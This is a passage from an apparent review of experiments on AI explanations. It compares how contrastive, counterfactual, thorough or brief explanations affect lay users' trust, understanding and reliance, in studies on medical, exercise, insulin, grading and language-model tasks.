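Testing truthfulness requires a working system, though it could be as simple as the four-rule tool for sore throats. Researchers could give some people a true explanation of the rules and others a false one of the same length, then ask everyone to predict the tool's advice for new patients. The two groups' predictions could differ even if both groups liked their explanations equally.

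The experiment also did not test reliance. Participants made no decision with the tool's help, and the tool never gave wrong advice. If a contrastive explanation made a woman fonder of a tool that had missed her tumour, and she put off seeing a doctor as a result, her higher rating for personal attachment would make the explanation look better in this experiment.

### What the trust scale measures

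How informative the 2020 ratings are depends on the quality of the scale used to collect them. Larasati and colleagues later ran many checks on the scale, and several are relevant to personal attachment, the only factor that differed.

They started with 18 statements, three for each factor, and asked 53 people on Mechanical Turk how important each one was for an AI health application. Seventeen got average ratings between 5.2 and 6.4 out of 7. The exception, at 3.0, was a personal attachment statement about feeling a sense of loss if the app became unavailable. The low rating is unsurprising, since few people would expect to feel that way about a cancer detector. The other two attachment statements scored 5.2 and 5.3, also near the bottom.

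The wording also caused problems. In interviews with nine lay people, most took the phrase "suitable for my style" to be about their lifestyle, and one thought of yoga apps. The researchers changed "style" to "preference", but the final version still combines suiting the user's preference with a sense of loss, so someone who likes the tool but wouldn't miss it has no good way to answer.

A focus group of eight students and staff at the Open University suggested two more factors. One was institutional credibility, the belief that a competent body has tested or certified the tool. The other was user autonomy, users' ability to make their own decisions, including whether to use the tool. Neither depends much on explanation style. A patient may trust a tool because a health service has approved it and pay little attention to the tool's explanations.

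Seven experts reviewed a longer list of statements, which was then cut to 16, two for each of eight factors. The survey gave this version to 300 people, who first answered questions about their general attitude to AI in healthcare, then watched a two-minute video of a real product, such as an app that detects skin cancer, and rated it. Answers to the statements within each factor were consistent, and the eight-factor structure fitted the data.

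Of the original six factors, personal attachment and faith correlated most strongly with people's prior attitude to medical AI (0.61 and 0.66, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the other four). An attachment score therefore partly reflects how a person already felt about medical AI. Measuring this attitude beforehand and adjusting for it can make an experiment more sensitive. Based on the survey's figures, doing so could have cut the smallest detectable difference in attachment from about 1.2 standard deviations to a little under 1, with little extra effort.

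The researchers also asked a separate group a single direct question about trust. All the factors correlated with the answers. Faith had the highest correlation, at 0.85, followed by personal attachment at 0.81, and understandability had the lowest, at 0.58.

When the researchers tried to predict the direct trust rating from all 16 statements together, only three contributed significantly. Two were about faith, one was about institutional credibility, and none were about personal attachment. The researchers concluded that the results did not support the scale's ability to predict trust. This may be too harsh, because it is hard to separate the contributions of statements that overlap so much. People's scores were fairly stable over an hour or less, with an agreement of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

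None of these checks compared the ratings with behaviour, so we can't say whether a one-point rise in personal attachment would make anyone more likely to follow the tool's advice. Larasati and colleagues write that reliance would be a more appropriate benchmark than another question about trust.

### From four styles to fourteen guidelines

In their 2021 interviews, the same researchers asked people what an explanation of a breast-cancer result should contain, rather than asking them to rate explanations already written. Lay participants gave a median importance of 10 out of 10 to information about the disease, its treatment, the next step, the data the user had entered and the tool's result. They gave a median of 7 to information about how the system reached its result. One participant said that someone who has just learned they have cancer won't be interested in how the system works.

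This is a problem for all four styles, because researchers usually define them by what an explanation says about the system's answer. A patient may care more about what the answer means and what to do next. The three AI specialists agreed that an explanation should cover how the system works, but their suggestions ranged from the features that mattered most to the name of the algorithm or its maker. Larasati and colleagues therefore made this component optional in their 14 guidelines.

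Interview participants responded well to contrast. They wanted to see pictures of healthy and affected breasts beside their own scan, whether the news was good or bad, so that they could judge for themselves whether the result made sense. This comparison resembles Miller's suggestion of using the normal case as the default foil, and it gives users something to check, which a verbal contrast may not. But a lay person could easily think their mammogram looked like the healthy one when a radiologist would see a tumour. The interviews can't show whether the pictures would improve anyone's judgement.

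Participants preferred a short explanation, with links or sections they could open for more detail, over a thorough one presented all at once. An AI specialist independently recommended the same arrangement. The 2020 experiment could not test it because each group read a fixed text. Layering the explanation this way may be the best way to reconcile completeness with brevity, although users who never open the details get only the short version.

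One optional guideline, titled "Simple and General", is about using plain wording that people of any educational background can follow. A plainly worded explanation can still go into the details of the case, so the guideline doesn't contradict the low ratings for the general text.

Truthfulness has no guideline of its own. The researchers may have taken it for granted, but the guideline on empathy could conflict with it. Participants gave empathy a median rating of 10 and wanted careful wording for bad news. One said it would be too aggressive for the tool to announce "you have cancer" and asked for something more reserved. Doctors in the study described giving bad news in stages, with an introduction before the diagnosis. A doctor can watch the patient and check that they have understood, but software that softens its wording may leave a patient unsure how serious the result is, even if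 every sentence is true.

Lay people gave a median rating of 8 to the idea that the system should explain itself only on request, and doctors and AI specialists said they usually worked that way. Larasati and colleagues still left this idea out because they understood European rules to require an explanation in every case.

They turned the guidelines into a prototype website for assessing breast scans and planned a controlled experiment to measure how much each guideline contributed to considered judgements about trust, using the 2020 trust scale and interviews. *Meaningful Explanation Effect on User's Trust in an AI Medical System* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2023) continues the work on designing explanations for non-experts.

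Larasati's doctoral research also moves away from comparing styles. Larasati reports preliminary findings on how the form of interaction influences trust, and encourages researchers to shift their focus from the content of explanations to how users receive and interact with them. A contrastive explanation might work differently if users could choose the foil themselves, which they couldn't do in the 2020 experiment.

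## Experiments on contrastive explanations

Unlike the 2020 comparison, later experiments on contrastive explanations had people make decisions. Their designers also had to choose a source for the foil, because in theory a contrast helps most when it addresses the answer the user already had in mind. A system can ask the user for that answer or guess it. If the task has only two possible answers, the system needs to do neither, because a user who disagrees with the advice must favour the other answer.

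### Guessing what the user would have chosen

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that guesses users' misconceptions. Their participants had to choose the best of seven exercises, such as boxing or swimming, for a fictional person. One of these people, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, gets little exercise, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The researchers wanted a task that lay people could do but that resembled choosing a medical treatment, where a doctor has to weigh several competing considerations.

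The system produces an explanation in four steps:

1. A task model picks the exercise to recommend. It scores how well each exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, using weights fitted to the judgements of an expert in human movement.
2. A second model predicts what a lay person would pick. It has the same structure, but the researchers fitted its weights to 100 choices that 20 people had made without help. Its top choice becomes the foil, unless that is also the recommended exercise, in which case the system takes its second choice.
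3. The system compares the two exercises on each consideration, using the expert's weights, and keeps only the considerations on which they differ.
4. A language model (GPT-4) turns these differences into prose and fills in small facts that a reader might lack, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

For Natalie, the system recommends pilates and the foil is resistance training. With invented scores, the third step looks like this:

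| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her fitness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Matches her preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula for the last column is w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil). Here g lists how well an exercise suits person x on each consideration, w holds the expert's weights, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The "fact" is the recommended exercise. Positive differences become reasons for the recommendation, negative ones become points in the foil's favour, and zeros are omitted. The resulting explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out her fitness and preferences because the two exercises suit them equally well.

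Buçinca and colleagues compared this with a "unilateral" explanation, which gives every reason in favour of pilates and mentions neither an alternative nor any drawback. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ in length and in whether they mention drawbacks, as well as in whether they compare pilates with an alternative.

The second model predicts the user's choice only roughly. In 69% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two exercises a lay person would prefer. For 60% of a new set of fictional people, its top choice matched the expert model's, so the foil would have been its second choice. The screen still introduced the foil as the exercise that many people would choose, which was probably untrue in some of these cases.

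### What people learned

The experiment had 628 participants, all adults in the United States. Each person first chose exercises for five fictional people without help. They then did 14 tasks in one of five conditions, and finally five more tasks without help. Their scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured how much they had learned.

| Explanation | Foil | Correct on last five tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
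|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% | – |
| Unilateral | None | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive | Random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after a first choice | Participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive | Predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations. The gap was 8 percentage points, which is 0.4 of a question out of five, or 0.35 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment, with a dozen people per style, was almost certainly too small to detect such a modest effect. Buçinca and colleagues had more than 120 people in each of the two groups compared here. They tested learning only at the end of the session, so it is not known how long the gain lasts.

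The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20% from the AI conditions, but not from the group without AI. Guessing among seven exercises would score 14% on average, so the rule removed weak performers from only one side of the comparison. The rule affects the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations much less, because it applied to both.

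The quality of the foil seems to have mattered, though the evidence is only suggestive. Random foils looked identical to predicted ones on the screen, and people who saw them learned only slightly more than the unilateral group. The difference between random and predicted foils was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Even a random exercise met some of each person's needs, so it was often worth considering. In medicine, a random foil would usually be a treatment for some other disease, so the gap might be much wider.

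The participant's own choice did no better as a foil than the system's guess, although it should have been the ideal foil. People shown their own choice scored 43% and those shown a predicted foil scored 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason it did no better is that the first group saw fewer contrasts, since they got a unilateral explanation whenever their choice matched the AI's. They also had to read repeatedly why their own answer was worse. They felt less competent, less free to decide and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil. But their first choices improved over the 14 tasks, and even their wrong choices moved closer to the expert's ranking.

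Accuracy during the 14 assisted tasks was about the same with predicted foils (56%) as with unilateral explanations (58%), and far higher than when people worked alone (about 30%). However, the AI was right on 10 of the 14 tasks (71%), so someone who copied every suggestion would have beaten the average participant.

### Two wrong answers side by side

Contrast did not help people notice the AI's four mistakes. On those tasks, participants with AI advice chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Participants had a limited ability to tell right advice from wrong. They accepted it about 73% of the time when it was right, judging from the averages, and 54% to 59% of the time when it was wrong, according to the table.

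The way the researchers created the mistakes partly explains this. They wanted errors that were not too obvious, so they used the mistake a lay person would be most likely to make as the wrong suggestion and the next most likely mistake as the foil. A participant who studied the comparison carefully was choosing between two wrong answers, because the right one appeared only in the list of options. The overreliance figures also include people who would have made the same mistake without advice.

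Earlier research had found that committing to an answer first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. In this experiment, overreliance was about as common whether or not people answered first. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation that directly addresses someone's answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit.

The explanations always gave true facts about exercise, even when the recommendation was wrong. This helps explain the gain in skill, since people can learn that pilates improves flexibility from an explanation that recommends the wrong exercise. People might learn false facts just as effectively, a risk the researchers acknowledge but did not test.

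### Rules and examples in diabetes advice

Participants in the exercise study learned about exercise, but *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) examined whether contrastive explanations also teach people how a system works. In each of two experiments, 45 healthy Dutch adults, split into three groups, imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. A fictional system advised them to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual before a meal, based on factors such as exercise, alcohol and sleep.

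One group saw rule-based contrasts, which give the conditions under which the advice would change. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature is below 10°C, and add that it would have advised a normal dose above 30°C. Another group saw example-based contrasts, which describe two past situations. For example, a lower dose proved correct yesterday, when it was 7°C, and a normal dose proved correct two months ago, when it was 31°C. The third group saw the advice without an explanation.

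In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones and picked the factor that had decided it. People who had read rules were better at picking the factor, although the group without explanations already picked correctly nearly 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice. Participants said afterwards that the explanations were hard to apply to new situations. Several also wanted to know why a rule held, and a temperature threshold, for example, doesn't explain why heat should affect insulin.

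The second experiment measured persuasion and accuracy with a system that was wrong a third of the time. Its errors came from slightly wrong thresholds. For instance, a higher dose was needed above 26°C, but the system didn't adjust for heat until 31°C. Participants could discover this during the first 18 situations, because the researchers told them after each decision whether it was correct.

In the 30 situations that followed, both explanation groups took the system's advice more often than the group without explanations. Their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

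Users could spot an error from the explanations only if they already knew the right threshold. On a 28°C day, a rule that mentions 31°C looks suspicious to someone who remembers that the true figure is 26°C. Anyone else would take it as a precise reason for the advice.

The evidence for persuasion is strong for examples (p < 0.001) but fragile for rules (p = 0.049). The analysis for rules excluded one participant, who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and van der Waa and colleagues report that the exclusion affected the outcome. The experiment also cannot show that the contrast persuaded people, because no group read an explanation without one. Explanations without a contrast can have the same effect. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's explanations increased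 reliance on both its right and wrong answers.

### Counterfactuals about defendants and forests

Counterfactual explanations are similar to contrastive ones. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts of the case that would have changed the system's answer, such as lower debts for Dana. A contrastive explanation, as Buçinca and colleagues use the term, compares two answers to the same set of facts. They note that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible answers.

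Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested counterfactuals on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people felt they knew more about the first subject. Each participant made 32 predictions, first on their own and then again after seeing a model's prediction.

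Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The model's prediction came either with no explanation or with one of four kinds: counterfactuals, the importance of each feature to the model in general, the contribution of each feature to that prediction, or similar past cases.

Many of the explanations met none of the three aims in the task that people knew little about. In the more familiar task, explanations that showed each feature's contribution met more of the aims than the others did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve the match between trust and the model's performance. A longer version of the work, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with models of different complexity. Many explanations again met none of the aims where people lacked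 expertise, and feature contributions worked better in familiar tasks even when the model was complex.

This result counts against the idea that a contrast works whenever it addresses the user's own alternative. Participants had already recorded a prediction and there were only two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed with the model, the foil was their own answer. Suppose a participant predicts that a defendant will not reoffend, and learns from the explanation that the model would have predicted the same if the defendant had one fewer arrest. The participant knows how close the case was, but still can't tell whether one arrest should matter so much.

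Counterfactuals may be more useful for other kinds of work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that they help people working in a team with a software agent, where anticipating what the agent will do is presumably useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. Its first study shows the system's prediction and explanation in separate stages, which can show whether the explanation improves decisions or mainly changes how confident people feel.

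### When people want a contrast

Studies of people's preferences support contrastive explanations more than studies of their decisions do. In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) asked users to judge explanations of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases using a series of questions about them. A basic explanation of a prediction lists only the questions and answers that led to it.

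Maruf and colleagues added a contrast when the system's answer conflicted with what a reasonable person might expect from background figures. In one example, the system gives a child priority for a place at a childcare centre, although the child already has good childcare. Among such children, 54% go on the waiting list and only 11% get a priority place, so a reader would expect this child to wait. The explanation presents waiting as the expected answer, then adds that children with good childcare almost always get priority when their parents' employment is challenging and their own health is average.

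This method takes the foil from statistics, so it needs no information about the individual user. The system can also leave out the contrast when the answer is unsurprising. Users generally considered these explanations at least as complete as the basic ones, at least as helpful for understanding the system and at least as likely to make them act on its prediction. They valued the contrast most when they had expected a different answer, as the theory predicts. Maruf and colleagues note that the explanations addressed plausible expectations, which may not be the ones users held.

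In a second study, users could ask follow-up questions about a prediction of their risk of heart disease. The researchers gave them the goal of understanding the prediction, changing it or keeping it the same. Whatever the goal, they most often asked which changes would lead to a specific different prediction. Users trying to change the prediction rated the answers highly, and the others also found them useful. These users picked the foil themselves, but they were rating explanations and made no decisions that could be right or wrong.

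Software that plans its own actions can also produce contrastive explanations. In Winikoff (2026), *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, an agent with explicit goals, beliefs and preferences has to fetch coffee. It can go to the kitchen with a staff card, get coffee from the office of its colleague Ann or buy it at a shop. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If they ask why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

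When the question names no foil, Winikoff's method finds every alternative the agent could have started on and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. The answer therefore gets longer as the number of possible foils grows. Buçinca and colleagues' system avoids this by assuming a single foil, which may be the wrong one.

Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, and that these raised trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But providing explanations had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. A shorter answer may therefore seem better partly because the longer one annoys people.

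The kind of explanation people appreciate varies with who they are, what the system is explaining, and when and how it explains it. Contrastive explanations are not the most preferred or the most understandable in general.

### Arguing both sides

All these explanations support the system's answer, even when they include a point in the foil's favor. A two-sided explanation instead gives reasons for each answer. Chenglei Si and colleagues tried this for fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), using a language model to explain why a claim might be true and why it might be false. According to Buçinca and colleagues, this reduced people's overreliance on the model's incorrect answers.

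The likely reason is that a claim is either true or false, so one of the two sides must support the right answer. Participants in the exercise study had no such help, because both the suggestion and the foil were wrong whenever the AI made a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues recommend testing what happens when the foil is better than the suggestion.

Even if explanations that argue both sides reduce overreliance, they may make people less accurate overall, because a good argument for the wrong side can also lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose that people accept 90% of a model's correct verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones with one-sided explanations, and 80% and 40% with two-sided ones. If the model is right on 80 claims out of 100, people judge 78 correctly with one-sided explanations and 76 with two-sided ones. If it is right on only 60, they judge 66 correctly with one-sided explanations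 and 72 with two-sided ones. With these invented rates, two-sided explanations improve accuracy only when the model is right less than 75% of the time.

A flawed explanation can have a similar effect by accident. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations contained inconsistencies, and also when it gave its sources. A contradiction presumably alerts the reader that something needs checking, as a deliberate counterargument would. Another way to raise doubt is to explain why the model is unsure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes these explanations from the usual kind, which connects the evidence only to the verdict.

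### What separates the successes from the failures

Using the person's own alternative as the foil was neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help. Explanations based on a rough guess at that alternative improved people's skill at choosing exercises. In the two-answer tasks, the foil matched the user's own answer whenever the user and the AI disagreed, but trust was no better calibrated. The content of the contrast probably mattered more. The exercise explanations contained facts about exercise that people could use again without the AI. The insulin rules and the counterfactuals mostly described where a particular system changes its answer, which helps little in judging whether that answer is right.

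Whether a contrastive explanation looks successful also depends on which outcome is measured. In the exercise study, people felt as competent, free and connected to the AI with random foils as with predicted ones, but they appear to have learned less with the random ones. Across everyone who had AI help, learning was unrelated to how competent they felt. Ratings of connection to the AI, which included a question about trust, rose slightly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.26) and almost as much with overreliance (0.22). A designer who used these ratings to choose between explanations could not tell whether the chosen explanation increased accuracy or overreliance.

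People who read the insulin rules rated their understanding of the system higher than people who read no explanation did. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people could predict the system's advice (−0.007).

The benefit also depends on the reader. Buçinca and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing new evidence against one's own beliefs. Among people who scored high, those who had seen predicted foils got 52% of the final tasks right, while those who had seen unilateral explanations got 40%. Among low scorers, the figures were 42% and 38%. To use a contrast, people have to consider why their first idea might be wrong, and some are more willing to do that than others.

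The contrastive explanation of Dana's refusal resembles the insulin rules because it gives the level of debt at which the advice would have changed. Based on the diabetes experiments, we would expect the loan officer to remember that debts decided the case and to follow the advice more readily, but not to get much better at spotting bad refusals. An officer inclined to approve Dana because of the six-year credit history might learn more from an explanation that listed the history as a point in Dana's favour, then gave evidence of how often borrowers with similar histories and repayments default.

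## Experiments on how much an explanation says

General and thorough explanations differ mainly in how much they tell the user, so experiments usually cover both by giving some people more information than others. The results are hard to interpret because the kind of information added, or the extra time it takes to read, could matter more than the amount.

### A music recommender explained on paper

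Kulesza and colleagues varied completeness and soundness separately in the explanations of their music recommender. Participants named five artists, and the system found people with similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm and collected the other artists those people played. Then 100 decision trees, using features such as loudness and tempo, voted on which songs by those artists the participant would like.

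Seventeen adults with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs. A researcher gave them explanations on paper and asked after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. The four groups got different material:

| Explanation | Reasons for the song | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Overview of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
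| Medium on both | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | An imitation using one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, people with the sound and complete version got three of the top four scores for understanding, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The best score was 8.4 out of 10. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best because they thought the sound and complete one would probably overwhelm people.

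Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with complete but unsound explanations scored second best on average, while people with sound but incomplete ones were among the worst. The two groups with highly complete explanations also named more of the features that the system used (5.5 per person on average, compared with 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6, compared with 6.3).

Kulesza and colleagues also report that people had a worse understanding of how the system chose artists as explanations became sounder. The study design probably caused this, rather than the accurate detail. Everyone with the least sound explanations also received the overview, which covered how the system chose artists, but half of the people with the soundest explanations never received it.

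The overview may also be the main reason completeness helped, and may have mattered more than the total amount of information. People rarely looked at it, but half of those who consulted it described the process correctly, a better rate than for any other sheet. The certainty figure also made the explanations more complete, but only two people mentioned it, once each.

These results come from about four people per group, with no significance tests. The scoring may also favour complete explanations, because people who have read more can make more correct statements.

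Trust was highest with the sound and complete version. The complete but unsound version got the three lowest ratings, and one participant couldn't see why it kept citing only loudness. However, people with this version thought working through the explanations was well worth the effort, more so than people with less complete ones. They had agreed to a session of up to two hours, so they may have been more patient than most users.

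Complete explanations also did not convince people that they had the whole picture. Everyone received a sheet listing every feature the system could use, yet every participant at some point assumed that the system used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant had read the sheet several times before asking whether the computer considered the lyrics.

### Fuller reasons for a diagnosis

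Unlike the music listeners, the clinicians in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) had to accept or reject advice. It came from a prototype that suggested diagnoses for balance disorders, a field in which none of them specialised. They typed in the details of up to eight invented patients, and the software returned diagnoses that the researchers had written in advance. Half of these diagnoses were wrong but plausible, because they shared some signs with the right one.

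One version of the prototype listed all the facts that supported the diagnosis, drawn from the patient's history, symptoms and examinations. The other listed only the examination results. The published results cover seven clinicians and 52 decisions:

| | Full list | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right diagnosis | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
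| Correct decisions overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Clinicians who saw the full list accepted more of the system's diagnoses, both right and wrong, than those who saw the shorter list, and were no more accurate. Three of the four with the full list came to trust the system more, as did one of the three with the shorter list. But individuals differed more than the groups did. In each group, one clinician accepted only one of the four wrong diagnoses and another accepted all four.

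The full list contained nothing new to the clinicians, who had just entered every fact on it. One clinician still took it as proof that the system was matching the patient's details with medical knowledge, and accepted all four wrong diagnoses. Another complained that the list only repeated what they already knew, and accepted just one wrong diagnosis.

Clinicians who saw the shorter list made a different mistake by concluding that the system ignored the patient's history and symptoms, and they trusted it less as a result. Grice's rule about quantity predicts this kind of inference. The loss of trust may be why this group rejected three correct diagnoses out of 12, although that is too few to be sure.

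Each diagnosis also came with a certainty percentage, either below 30% or above 75%. The percentage had little effect: clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses with high percentages and 18 of the 26 with low ones. Four clinicians made comments showing that they didn't understand it. Ignoring the percentage didn't make their decisions less accurate in this study, because the researchers had designed it so that diagnoses with high percentages were wrong as often as those with low ones.

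When Bussone and colleagues asked clinicians what would have helped, the clinicians described information that a longer list of supporting facts would not have provided. They wanted evidence against the diagnosis, an explanation of how the findings related to the disease, and an indication of how much each fact counted. In about a quarter of cases, they wanted to see alternative diagnoses.

### When more information lowers trust

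Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, found that extra information can also reduce trust. The setting was an online course in which students graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, generous or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see one of three texts with their grade:

- The shortest gave the grade and mentioned only that it came from the student's peers.
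- The middle one added that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- The longest also showed each peer's original grade and how the system had adjusted them.

Students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6 and counted students as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points higher than the final result.

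| Average trust | Shortest text | Middle text | Longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed students | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Other students | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Across all students, the text made no clear difference (p = 0.42), but its effect depended on whether they were disappointed (p = 0.035). Kizilcec concludes that building trust requires giving neither too little information nor too much.

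The evidence for the fall in trust is stronger than the evidence for the rise. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 and about 0.03 for the fall to 2.77, assuming that half of the students given each text were disappointed. The middle text closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the others partly because the others trusted the grading less.

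Again, the texts differed in kind as well as length. The middle one presented the adjustment as a way to make grades fairer, while the longest drew attention back to the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that this reminded students of an outcome they thought unfair, or that the figures confused them. Some students may instead have had good reason to distrust the system, after seeing that several peers had rated their essay above the final grade. The experiment measured trust but didn't check whether the adjusted grades were accurate, so we can't tell which text produced the right amount of trust.

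### Reading too much into a clear explanation

A different risk with short, clear explanations is that people infer things the explanations don't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read explanations of models that predict a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

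Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall, which is close to a general explanation because it leaves out the individual patient. The chart showed whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether higher BMI and insulin would raise someone's predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

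Participants judged the settled statement correctly 68% of the time with the bar chart, 85% with a plot of how the prediction changed with two measurements, 53% with a counterfactual explanation, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation.

People did much worse at recognising what an explanation left open. They scored highest with counterfactuals, but 39% was only slightly better than guessing among three answers. They scored significantly lower with the bar chart and the plot, which they had understood most easily, though not significantly lower than with the model itself.

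People who wrongly inferred something an explanation left open were also more confident than people who recognised that it could not be inferred. The difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself. Some participants may have avoided answering "impossible to infer" because they expected survey questions to have an answer, so the error rates could be lower in ordinary use. Participants made these mistakes even though all the explanations were true of the models.

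The same could happen with Dana's loan. An officer who reads "People with heavy debts for their income often fail to repay" might infer that debts alone decided the case or that the savings didn't count, though the sentence supports neither conclusion.

Applicants may not want such a broad statement. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), consumers preferred specific reasons for loan decisions and broader ones for targeted adverts. They also accepted some complexity when the researchers compared explanations citing three factors with ones citing six. These preferences don't show which version people understood better.

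### How long people look

A thorough explanation can help only if people read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations but found that participants often barely looked at them. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first prediction, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final prediction. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the advice, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

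In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction for readers to pick the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% failed the test.

The results suggest that participants took the task seriously, although the researchers first suspected otherwise. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's advice, and those who made their final choice within two seconds did no worse than the rest. The hidden instruction happened to be in an easy case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

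People spent the longest time on the text, about four times as long as on advice without an explanation. The text was also persuasive, although it contained the same information as the chart. Among readers with no experience of AI, 76.7% switched to the AI's answer when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among readers with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns only after their original plan had failed, so the subgroup figures need confirming, but they suggest that extra words can persuade people without adding information.

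Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, found a similar problem in explanations of cancer risk shown to the public and medical students. A simpler method seemed to produce more trust and a stronger sense of understanding than a more complex one. But when the researchers separated the formats, only the text version of the simpler method did better than the complex method's chart. An experiment that compares a general sentence with a thorough table may likewise measure a preference for sentences.

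### Longer answers from language models

Researchers can lengthen a language model's explanation without changing its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this in three experiments with 179 people, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each participant saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

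The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest, typically nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". A short explanation added a reason and typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, while a long one had 64 to 115. The researchers varied the expressed certainty independently of length.

People became more confident in the answers as the explanations got longer. The evidence of a difference between short and long explanations was strong (a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none), and the evidence of a difference between no explanation and a short one was even stronger.

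Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the chance that a participant gave the right one the higher probability is 57% with bare answers and 54% with long explanations. Guessing would give 50%. The data favoured no real difference between bare answers and long explanations by about four to one.

The participants knew too little about the topics to check the reasons. In the multiple-choice experiments they could also choose their own answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. An expert might have benefited more from the longer explanations.

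The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models would answer far more of these questions correctly, and high confidence would more often be justified. But lay users would still have to find the remaining errors, and longer explanations did not help them do that here. Kim and colleagues found that a model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, which suggests that the added confidence can affect decisions too.

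### A short statement with details on request

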